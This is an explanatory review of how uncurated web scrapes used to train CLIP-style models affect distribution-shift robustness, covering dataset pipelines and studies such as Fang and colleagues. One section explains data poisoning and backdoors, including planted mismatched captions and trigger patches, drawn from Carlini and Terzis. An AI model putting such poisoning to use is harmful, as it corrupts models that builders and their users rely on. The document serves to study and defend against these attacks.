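# How noisy web training data affects out-of-distribution robustness and exposure to poisoning

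## How web training sets are collected, and what robustness and poisoning mean

Models that recognise images or produce text learn from a training set, a large collection of examples. Until around 2021, the usual training set for image recognition was ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs that online workers sorted into 1,000 classes. Many newer models learn instead from web scrapes, which software collects from public web pages. Each scrape contains hundreds of millions or billions of examples, and nobody checks them one by one.

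In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) weighed the benefits and dangers of training on uncurated web data, which no person has reviewed item by item. Such data is cheap, whereas the labels of ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars. Training on uncurated data also improves out-of-distribution robustness, which means the model keeps more of its accuracy on test data from a different distribution than the reference test set. But anyone who can publish on the web can try to plant examples in a scrape. Because no one reviews the data before training, Carlini and Terzis thought it likely that at least one adversary would do so. They called the resulting attacks a significant threat and asked whether training on "noisy and uncurated Internet scrapes" is desirable at all.

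The word "noisy" seems to cover the lack of review, the sloppy captions and the variety of web data all at once. One of these may produce the robustness and another the exposure to poisoning. Telling them apart requires knowing how such a dataset is collected.

### From a crawl to a training set

Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month. A recent snapshot holds around 3 billion pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes turning such snapshots into the largest public set of image-text pairs of its time.

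Their software first found every image with alt-text in each page's code. Alt-text is the short description that a browser or screen reader can use in place of the picture. A language detector sorted the texts into English, another language, or no clear language. Some 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images. The software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. Finally, it scored every pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. The published files contain each image's web address, text and scores.

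DataComp, a later project, uses much the same process but adds classifiers that discard toxic material, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). For CLIP's own training set, OpenAI instead drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query, 400 million in all (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). OpenAI did not release this set, and most replications use LAION's data, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

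People in these projects inspect some of the data to set rules for the rest. For an earlier and smaller set, *LAION-400M* (2021), the builders chose the similarity cut-off of 0.3 after inspecting examples. For LAION-5B, they viewed a random sample of the pairs without a clear language and found mostly names of products and places. No one looked at the other billions of pairs, and LAION-5B was later found to contain links to suspected child sexual abuse material, even though it had gone through an automatic filter for illegal content. LAION responded with a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes this episode.

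Text corpora go through a similar sequence. According to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), seven of the best-known open corpora share four steps: text extraction, filtering by simple rules, removal of duplicates, and filtering by a trained model. The documentation of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how many web documents remained after each stage.

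| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |

Classifiers then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the builders sampled more heavily from some groups than from others. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages. It draws on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those in the crawl. Data called "uncurated" may therefore still have been filtered. The account of this data preparation mentions manual annotators only once, in the separate processing of academic PDFs, where they helped decide which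 kinds of document contain personal information to exclude.

FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face, shows how people and rules work together. To find near-copies, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, cut each document into overlapping runs of five words, computed 112 hash values (short numerical fingerprints) from them and divided these into 14 groups of 8. They counted two documents as duplicates if all the values in any one group matched, a setting meant to catch pages at least 75% alike. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, but models trained on the result hardly improved. When they inspected what was left of an old snapshot, they found more advertisements and lists of keywords than in the text they had removed, so they switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

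They set other rules by comparing a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. Documents in which at most 12% of lines end with a punctuation mark were more common in the worse version, so the pipeline drops them. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset, a language model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier trained on most of those ratings scored the rest of the corpus. A person in this process may read hundreds of pages, perhaps thousands, but the resulting rule is applied to billions.

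### How CLIP learns and classifies

Carlini and Terzis made their claim about CLIP and similar models. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

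Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. The software computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, *N* × *N* values, and adjusts both encoders so that the *N* true pairs score high and the *N*² − *N* false ones low. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion combinations each. Write *c*(*i*, *j*) for the similarity of image *i* with caption *j*. The loss for image *i*, the quantity that training pushes down, is

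loss(*i*) = −log [ exp(*s* · *c*(*i*, *i*)) / Σ_*j* exp(*s* · *c*(*i*, *j*)) ]

where *s* is a scale factor that the model learns, with an upper limit of 100. The same loss with images and captions exchanged asks each caption to pick out its image, and training minimises the average of the two. Nothing in the formula tests whether a caption is true. A caption counts as correct for an image because the two stood together on a web page.

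After training, CLIP can sort images into classes without having seen labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's vector. For example, if a picture shows a dog, the captions "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" might have similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 (invented figures). With the scale at 100, these become 27 and 22, and the probability of "dog" is e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²²), or about 99.3%. Small differences in angle can therefore produce large differences in probability. The procedure is the same for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on which the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's own training examples.

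The other common use of CLIP is as a feature extractor, which means fitting a simple classifier to its image vectors with labelled data. In both uses, the position of an image's vector determines its predicted class, and training on the scraped pairs shaped that position.

### Measuring robustness

A natural distribution shift is a difference between test sets that comes from real variation in the images. ImageNet has several companion test sets with such shifts. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that an older model misclassified. Synthetic shifts come from altering existing images computationally, such as by adding blur or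 simulated fog.

Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on its companions too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, the other 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted set but loses 14 points on the way there, against 5 for its rival. To separate robustness from general accuracy they defined effective robustness:

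ρ(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − β(acc_reference(*f*))

Here β is the shifted accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy. It comes from a straight line fitted to the shifted and reference accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models, with each accuracy *p* converted to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On ImageNetV2, the models lie almost exactly on this line.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. At those rates, an ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet would score 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) = 63%. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would score 69% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. The ordinary model's effective robustness is zero.

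A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings. On one set of video frames, models hardened against tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. ρ also depends on the classifier applied to a model's image vectors. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's vectors with ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared.

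It is also unclear how much CLIP's score reflects robustness, because its web scrape of 400 million pairs may include some of the test images or very similar ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes the reported robustness at least in part to this overlap.

### Poisoning, backdoors and other kinds of failure

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In the notation of Carlini and Terzis, the attacker adds a set of examples *P* to a clean training set *X*, and the victim unknowingly trains on *X* ∪ *P*. The poison count is the number of planted examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. For example, 300 planted pairs among 3 million give a poison rate of 0.01%.

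In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen input wrong. To make a model take a particular photograph for a basketball, the attacker would plant copies of that photograph with captions about basketball. A backdoor works on any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker puts a small checkerboard patch on many different pictures and captions them all as the same wrong class. If the attack succeeds, the model assigns that class to any picture with the patch and treats other pictures normally. Carlini and Terzis found that a few planted examples can be enough. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants to degrade the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs.

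A training set's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence what enters it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away with firewalls and passwords, whereas dataset creators "often invite the outside world in". An attacker can place corrupted data on the web and wait for a harvesting program to collect it. Some systems, such as chatbots and spam filters, also learn directly from what users send them.

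Poisoning happens before or during training. In an evasion attack, also called an adversarial example, the attacker instead changes an input to the finished model, often by amounts too small for a person to see. Robustness to natural shifts does not protect a model from such changes. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes the original CLIP as "completely non-robust" to them, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise treats CLIP's weakness to imperceptible perturbations as an open problem. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that CLIP models trained to resist such perturbations can become more vulnerable to natural adversarial inputs, which it defines to include images with misleading text laid over them. The earlier and much larger comparison by Taori and colleagues, which covered 204 ImageNet models, found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all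 to natural ones.

Tests of out-of-distribution robustness usually don't reveal poisoning, because a test set of sketches or new photographs contains neither the attacker's chosen photograph nor the trigger, except by accident. A backdoored model can therefore score as well as a clean one, and high effective robustness is not evidence that the training data were free of planted examples.

### What "noisy" can mean

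Collecting a dataset without human review gives an attacker a chance to poison it. Carlini and Terzis point out that the builders of automatic cleaning steps like those described above meant them to remove obvious label noise, not to serve as a security mechanism.

Mismatch noise consists of captions or labels that do not describe the item they belong to. In YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, many titles are file names generated by cameras. Radford and colleagues kept only images with natural-language titles or descriptions in English, which left 15 million. But unreviewed text can still match its image. Fang and colleagues recovered the original, unedited Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, and in 94% of cases the text contained the name of the picture's class. ImageNet's workers had already selected these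 pictures for showing their class clearly, so the share in a raw scrape is presumably lower.

An image-caption pair planted by an attacker can be mismatched in the same way as a carelessly captioned one, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about basketball. But careless errors vary, while an attacker's errors all point to one class. An attack on one input can therefore succeed even if few pairs in the whole dataset are mismatched.

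Diversity is the range of subjects, styles, places and languages that a dataset covers. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness mainly to this. Diversity doesn't require bad captions or a lack of review. OpenAI sought it deliberately with its 500,000 queries, and a careful team with enough money could in principle review a diverse dataset by hand. Filters can reduce diversity. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), only about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl pass FineWeb's test for English, so that rule alone excludes most of the crawl, regardless of quality. FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier favours pages on teaching, history and politics, and removes many on entertainment, travel and business, however well written.

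## Which property of web data makes models robust

CLIP, which OpenAI presented in 2021, differed from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways. It learned from far more images, the images came from all over the web, they were paired with captions instead of class labels, the loss was contrastive, and the model classified images using written prompts. Any of these differences could have produced its effective robustness. Radford and colleagues had already varied the network's architecture and size and found that neither affected the robustness of their models. In 2022, Fang and colleagues examined the other five differences and concluded that the training distribution, meaning the kind of images the model learned from, accounted for almost all of the gain. Later experiments support this conclusion for photographs but give a less flattering explanation of CLIP's success on paintings and sketches.

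### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues relied on earlier evidence about training set size. Taori and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, had trained models on random subsets of a training set and found that accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. With less data, a model does worse on both ImageNet and its companion test sets, as the fitted line predicts. Training set size therefore helps explain why CLIP is accurate, but not why it lies above the line.

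To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both a class label and the original text written for them. No existing dataset had both, so they built ImageNet-Captions, which contains the 463,622 ImageNet images whose original Flickr text they recovered. They started with the 14.2 million web addresses in an older ImageNet release, kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 classes of the usual training set, and removed images missing from that set and texts containing profanity. The text is in 127 languages, and about 90% of it is English.

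Fang and colleagues then trained two kinds of model on the same pictures. One was a CLIP model that learned from the captions, with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as its image encoder. The other added an ordinary classification layer to the same image encoder and learned from the class labels. On most shifted test sets, both fell close to the same line, well short of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. Using cleaner captions, each consisting of "A photo of a" and the class name, raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5% but did not improve robustness either.

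The opposite experiment removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. This dataset, YFCC-15M, is the part of the Flickr collection YFCC100M with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that gives two altered copies of the same picture similar vectors. To turn this encoder into a classifier, they searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept only images whose text matched exactly one class. This left 1.69 million images, 11.4% of the original, in a dataset called YFCC-Classification. Class sizes ranged from 1 to 280,351 images.

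The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness. Replacing the language model with a simple text search therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, although the experiment did not remove language entirely because the labels still came from the captions.

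Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the sentence around the class name, used synonyms, and surrounded the name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time on every test set, so it loses no accuracy under a distribution shift. Mixing CLIP with such a classifier produced the same apparent gain as these accuracy-lowering prompts.

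Tests of the contrastive loss used models trained on ImageNet images with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which compare altered copies of images without text. These models showed little or no effective robustness.

The case for the training distribution thus rests partly on ruling out other explanations, but there is also direct evidence. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a language model. The website of origin can't explain the difference, because ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come from Flickr. ImageNet's workers picked photographs that clearly showed one of 1,000 classes, whereas YFCC contains whatever Flickr's users uploaded with an English text. Fang and colleagues described the robust distributions as more diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of distribution matters, but they do not isolate diversity from other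 differences between the datasets.

### Loss and architecture with the data held fixed

The models trained on ImageNet-Captions were not very accurate, so Fang and colleagues relied on the linear trend to extend their conclusion to more accurate models. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues doubted that this extrapolation was reliable. They built JANuS, a dataset of images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC that covers 100 ImageNet classes. Every image has both a label and a caption, and both caption-trained and label-trained models can reach high accuracy on it.

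With about 120,000 training images, the two kinds of model performed almost equally. With about 480,000 or more, the label-trained models did better on the shifted sets. A ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million JANuS images matched the accuracy and robustness of OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

"Robustness" in this comparison means average accuracy over four shifted test sets, so a model can score higher by being better at the task. The test also covers only the 100 classes for which Feuer and colleagues had collected their training data, whereas CLIP was trained on pictures of all kinds of things. Their result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions are not the source of the robustness, but for these reasons it doesn't show that captions reduce effective robustness.

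Some of their other figures support the idea that the training distribution matters. The table gives results for ResNet-50 models trained with labels and tested on the same 100 classes.

| Training images | Approximate number | Accuracy on reference set | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
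| ImageNet-21k (a larger ImageNet release) and ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |

When the training sets are the same size, the JANuS model is almost 5 points less accurate than the ImageNet model on the reference set and 15 points more accurate on the shifted sets. Training on ten times as many ImageNet pictures closes only about a fifth of the gap on the shifted sets. The larger number of pictures per tested class in JANuS probably doesn't explain this gap, because it should also have helped on the reference set, where the ImageNet model is ahead.

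Architecture poses the more serious challenge to the 2022 account. Feuer and colleagues compared VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with VOLO-D5, a more recent design, both trained only on ImageNet. VGG-16 scored 25% on sketches and 20% on ImageNet-A, while VOLO-D5 scored 55% and 71%. Feuer and colleagues report that the gain was out of proportion to the difference in reference accuracy, and that some newer architectures no longer lie on the line that Taori and colleagues fitted in 2020. But newer designs aren't always better. On JANuS, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did worse than the ResNet-50 at every size Feuer and colleagues tried.

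The role of language is also not fully settled. Feuer and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues, who argued that training with captions produces more robust models than SimCLR training on images alone if the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. That work concerned transfer to new tasks, a different setting from the one Fang and colleagues studied. Given these results, "almost exclusively" overstates the influence of data. The original finding still stands for CLIP itself, because Radford and colleagues tried several architectures and sizes and saw no effect on robustness.

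### Six web sources and their mixtures

If the training distribution matters most, one would like to know which distributions are good. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources:

- YFCC, 15 million pairs from Flickr
- LAION, a random sample of 15 million pairs
- Conceptual Captions, 12 million web images with their alt-text
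- RedCaps, 12 million pairs from 350 hand-picked forums on Reddit
- Shutterstock, 15 million pairs from the stock photo agency
- WIT, 5 million pairs from Wikipedia

These numbers are small next to CLIP's 400 million. The comparison relies on the finding that the amount of data does not affect effective robustness. Earlier work had confirmed this for random subsets as small as 1% of a training set.

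No source was best on all four natural shifts tested. All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's own. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet's household objects. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia's carefully curated pairs did not always outperform sources with minimal filtering.

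When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this intermediate trend. When they varied the proportions within a fixed total of 15 million, the trend moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models with equal weights gave the same trend as training one model on an equal mixture. A dataset builder can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the combined data.

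They explain the dilution with a simplified model in which each example belongs to one of two classes. Its features consist of a signal, which points in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other, and random noise. Every dataset, whether for training or testing, has its own signal direction. A linear classifier learns roughly the direction *θ* of its training data, and it does well on a test set whose direction is similar. Nguyen and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function, which plays the same role here as the logarithmic conversion in the definition of effective robustness. Shifted accuracy then lies on a straight line against reference accuracy, with the slope

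slope(*θ*) = [ *q*_shifted · cos(*θ*_shifted, *θ*) ] / [ *q*_reference · cos(*θ*_reference, *θ*) ]

Here cos(*a*, *b*) is the cosine of the angle between directions *a* and *b*, and *q* measures how strongly the signal stands out from the noise in each test set. The amount of training data and the details of the training algorithm cancel out, so every model trained on the same distribution lies on the same line.

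Training on a mixture gives the weighted average of the two sources' signals. According to their Theorem 2, the mixture's slope always lies between the slopes of the two sources. This is because the mixture's slope is a ratio of sums, like the combined pass rate of two school classes, which lies between the classes' separate pass rates.

In an invented example, the reference direction is at 0° and the shifted direction is at 60°, with equal *q*. A source at 0° has a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5. A source at 30° has a slope of cos 30° / cos 30° = 1. An equal mixture of the two, with equally strong signals, points to 15° and has a slope of cos 45° / cos 15°, or about 0.73. With these slopes, models that score 84% on the reference set would score 69%, 84% and 77% on the shifted set. Real image encoders are not linear classifiers, so the theorem illustrates how dilution can arise but does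 not prove that it must arise in CLIP. The measured trends did show this dilution, including in mixtures of more than two sources.

These results complicate the claim that diversity produces robustness. A mixture of Flickr photographs and general web images covers more subjects and styles than either source alone, yet on any single shift it is less robust than the better of the two. Nguyen and colleagues warn against sampling at random from all available sources to make a dataset more "diverse", and advise builders to test each source separately and take more from the better ones. Following this advice requires knowing which shifts will matter. A builder who does not know may still prefer a mixture, because an intermediate result on every shift can be better than an excellent result on sketches and a poor one on household objects.

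### Whether the shifted test sets were unfamiliar to CLIP

ImageNet contains few sketches or paintings, so ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution for a model trained on it, but a web scrape contains many such images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near-copy.

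To find out how much of the robustness came from training images that resembled the test images, the researchers removed those images and trained CLIP again. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION image-caption pairs and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. For each test sketch, they used an existing CLIP model's image vectors to find the closest ImageNet image, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that one. This left the large dataset no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

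Removing the 8.3 million training images that closely matched the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on those sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The model trained without them scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet model with that score would reach about 14% on the sketches, so an effective robustness of about 31 points remained. On ImageNet-R, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches between training and test images explain a small part of CLIP's advantage on these test sets.

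However, the deletion left in sketches that didn't closely resemble any test image, so a sketch of a cat could still help the model recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether they preserved fine texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category would belong there. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The set from the 2023 experiment that excluded close matches to all six test sets still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

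They assembled a training set of 57 million photographs from the images that passed these thresholds, and compared it with sets of the same size that contained renditions. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they also removed misplaced images.

| Training set, 57 million pairs each | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
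| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, and effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also fell. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs is unlikely to eliminate it. Much of the apparent generalisation to unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training. On the three photographic shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the model trained only on photographs was as robust as models trained on the full range of LAION images.

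The two experiments test different things, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the later one as a challenge to the earlier. CLIP needs to have seen sketches, but not close relatives of the test sketch. The model trained only on photographs still got some renditions right, though, and models with more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on test renditions. A modest share of renditions was enough. A model trained on the random LAION sample, which contained an estimated 8% to 14% clear renditions plus many ambiguous images, did almost as well as one trained on the set with 13 million renditions (23%).

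For the photographic shifts, it remains unclear what in the scraped data makes models robust. Web photographs presumably include more strange angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, so the explanation could again be coverage of the test conditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain in their 2023 study that this would be hard to test, because a classifier can separate sketches from photographs but the pictures in ImageNet-A have no common style to filter out. They also found that CLIP matched its usual accuracy on the ImageNet test sets after training on only 100 million LAION images, a quarter of the original dataset. They selected this subset by dropping the images least similar to the tests, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

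Someone who only needs a model to recognise sketches may not care whether it generalises or has seen many sketches. But the distinction matters for inputs that are rare on the web. Good results on ImageNet-Sketch give little reason to expect good results on an unusual kind of medical scan, for example.

### Where web data makes CLIP do worse

Researchers designed most of the shifted test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built one around CLIP's weaknesses in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations, removed unclear ones by hand and labelled the backgrounds. They then looked for animals that a particular CLIP model recognised much better against one background than another. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds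 of animal, with 7,174 photographs in an easy group and 5,926 in a hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group, including models trained on other datasets. ImageNet models were less affected. Depending on the shift, then, models trained on web data can be less robust than ImageNet models, the reverse of what Radford and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models pick up correlations in their training data, such as polar bears appearing on snow. A dataset may contain photographs, paintings and sketches of polar bears and still show nearly all of them on snow.

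Better-filtered data and larger models improved robustness, but more data did not reliably do so. All the models in the table use the same large vision transformer as their image encoder.

| Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

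Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than 2 points, while training on a smaller set with stricter filtering nearly halved it. Among models trained on the 2 billion LAION pairs, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the smallest image encoder to 10.6 for the largest. This doesn't fit well with Radford and colleagues' claim, based on other shifts, that network size has no effect on CLIP's robustness.

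The comparison with ImageNet models needs some caution because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs based on a CLIP model's failures, and any model would do badly on a test built from its own mistakes. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it was built from an ImageNet model's mistakes. Performance also drops in CLIP models that weren't used to choose the photographs, which shows that they share the weakness, but not that CLIP models are generally less robust than ImageNet models.

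The role of the background is also somewhat uncertain. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a method that hides groups of related pixels and records how CLIP's prediction changes. It attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used software to cut the objects out of images before classifying them, and accuracy improved on CounterAnimal and four other datasets with misleading backgrounds. This seems to favour the background explanation, but one of their procedures also crops the picture to the object and enlarges it, so an improvement could come from the change in size. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses CounterAnimal for a different purpose, repeats the original explanation without testing it.

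CLIP models have weaknesses besides misleading correlations, and some may be greater. *From What to How* (2025) traces confident predictions for ImageNet classes to components inside the image encoder and identifies more than 220 failure cases. CLIP models resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers, but they were significantly worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text inside images. Larger models again did better. The problem with ambiguous names comes from learning and classifying through language, and using class labels from a fixed list avoids it.

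This recent work examines CLIP models that are already trained, so it shows more about where they fail than about what made them robust. The 2022 explanation still holds in a narrower form. The training distribution is the main reason CLIP models do better than ImageNet models on the standard natural shifts. But the benefit depends on whether the training data cover the test conditions, and it can become a disadvantage where web pictures are one-sided. Architecture and model size also matter more than the first experiments suggested.

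### What the lack of review contributes

None of the successful explanations attributes robustness to a lack of human review. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-Captions, for which people had selected the images but had not reviewed the text. Training on that text gave no more effective robustness than training on the reviewed labels. Among the six web sources, the amount of curation did not determine which one produced the most robust models, and models trained on more strictly filtered datasets did better on CounterAnimal. Mismatched captions may affect accuracy, but nothing here suggests that they are the source of the robustness.

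The lack of review helps indirectly, by allowing datasets to be larger and more varied. ImageNet's builders had to choose a list of classes and then pay people to check that each picture fit one of them. The list limited what the dataset could contain, and the cost of checking limited its size. Using captions that already exist on the web removes both limits. Fang and colleagues likewise said that language supervision makes it easier to train on diverse images because nobody has to supply consistent class labels. CLIP's training set has more than 300 times as many images as ImageNet's, and labelling them all by hand would have been a much larger job.

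Review can also reduce diversity directly. If workers keep only pictures that show an object clearly, they remove the odd angles and partial views that later appear in a shifted test set. This may partly explain why Flickr photographs produced more robust models in YFCC than in ImageNet. Reviewers could instead keep unusual pictures and reject only false or malicious captions, which the argument above implies would preserve most of the robustness.

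No experiment described here compares models trained on a diverse scrape before and after people checked every pair. The conclusion that review itself does not harm robustness rests instead on comparisons between datasets that also differ in other ways. It is still better supported than the alternative, that robustness requires unreviewed data. If it is right, robustness and exposure to poisoning occur together in web scrapes because checking hundreds of millions of pairs is expensive, and a cheaper way to check them could reduce the exposure without sacrificing robustness.

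## What mismatched captions and labels do on their own

Researchers can study mismatch noise by corrupting some of the labels or captions in an existing dataset, since checking every pair in a large scrape by hand is too expensive for an experiment. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with ImageNet and with the 15 million captioned Flickr pictures of YFCC. A little mismatch noise made the models slightly better at some new tasks, but every noise level tested lowered their accuracy under distribution shift. Mismatch noise is therefore unlikely to be the source of CLIP's robustness. The evidence from language models is more mixed, and most of it doesn't concern robustness.

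### Corrupting labels and captions in a fixed set of images

To test the effect of noise, the researchers trained two groups of models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The first group learned from ImageNet's class labels, and the researchers changed the labels of randomly chosen images to other classes. The second group were CLIP models trained on Flickr images and captions from YFCC, and the researchers swapped captions between randomly chosen image-caption pairs. They added noise to 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. At 5%, about 64,000 ImageNet images had a wrong label and about 750,000 YFCC images had another image's caption. Even at 0%, the YFCC data still contained any mismatches that Flickr users had produced themselves.

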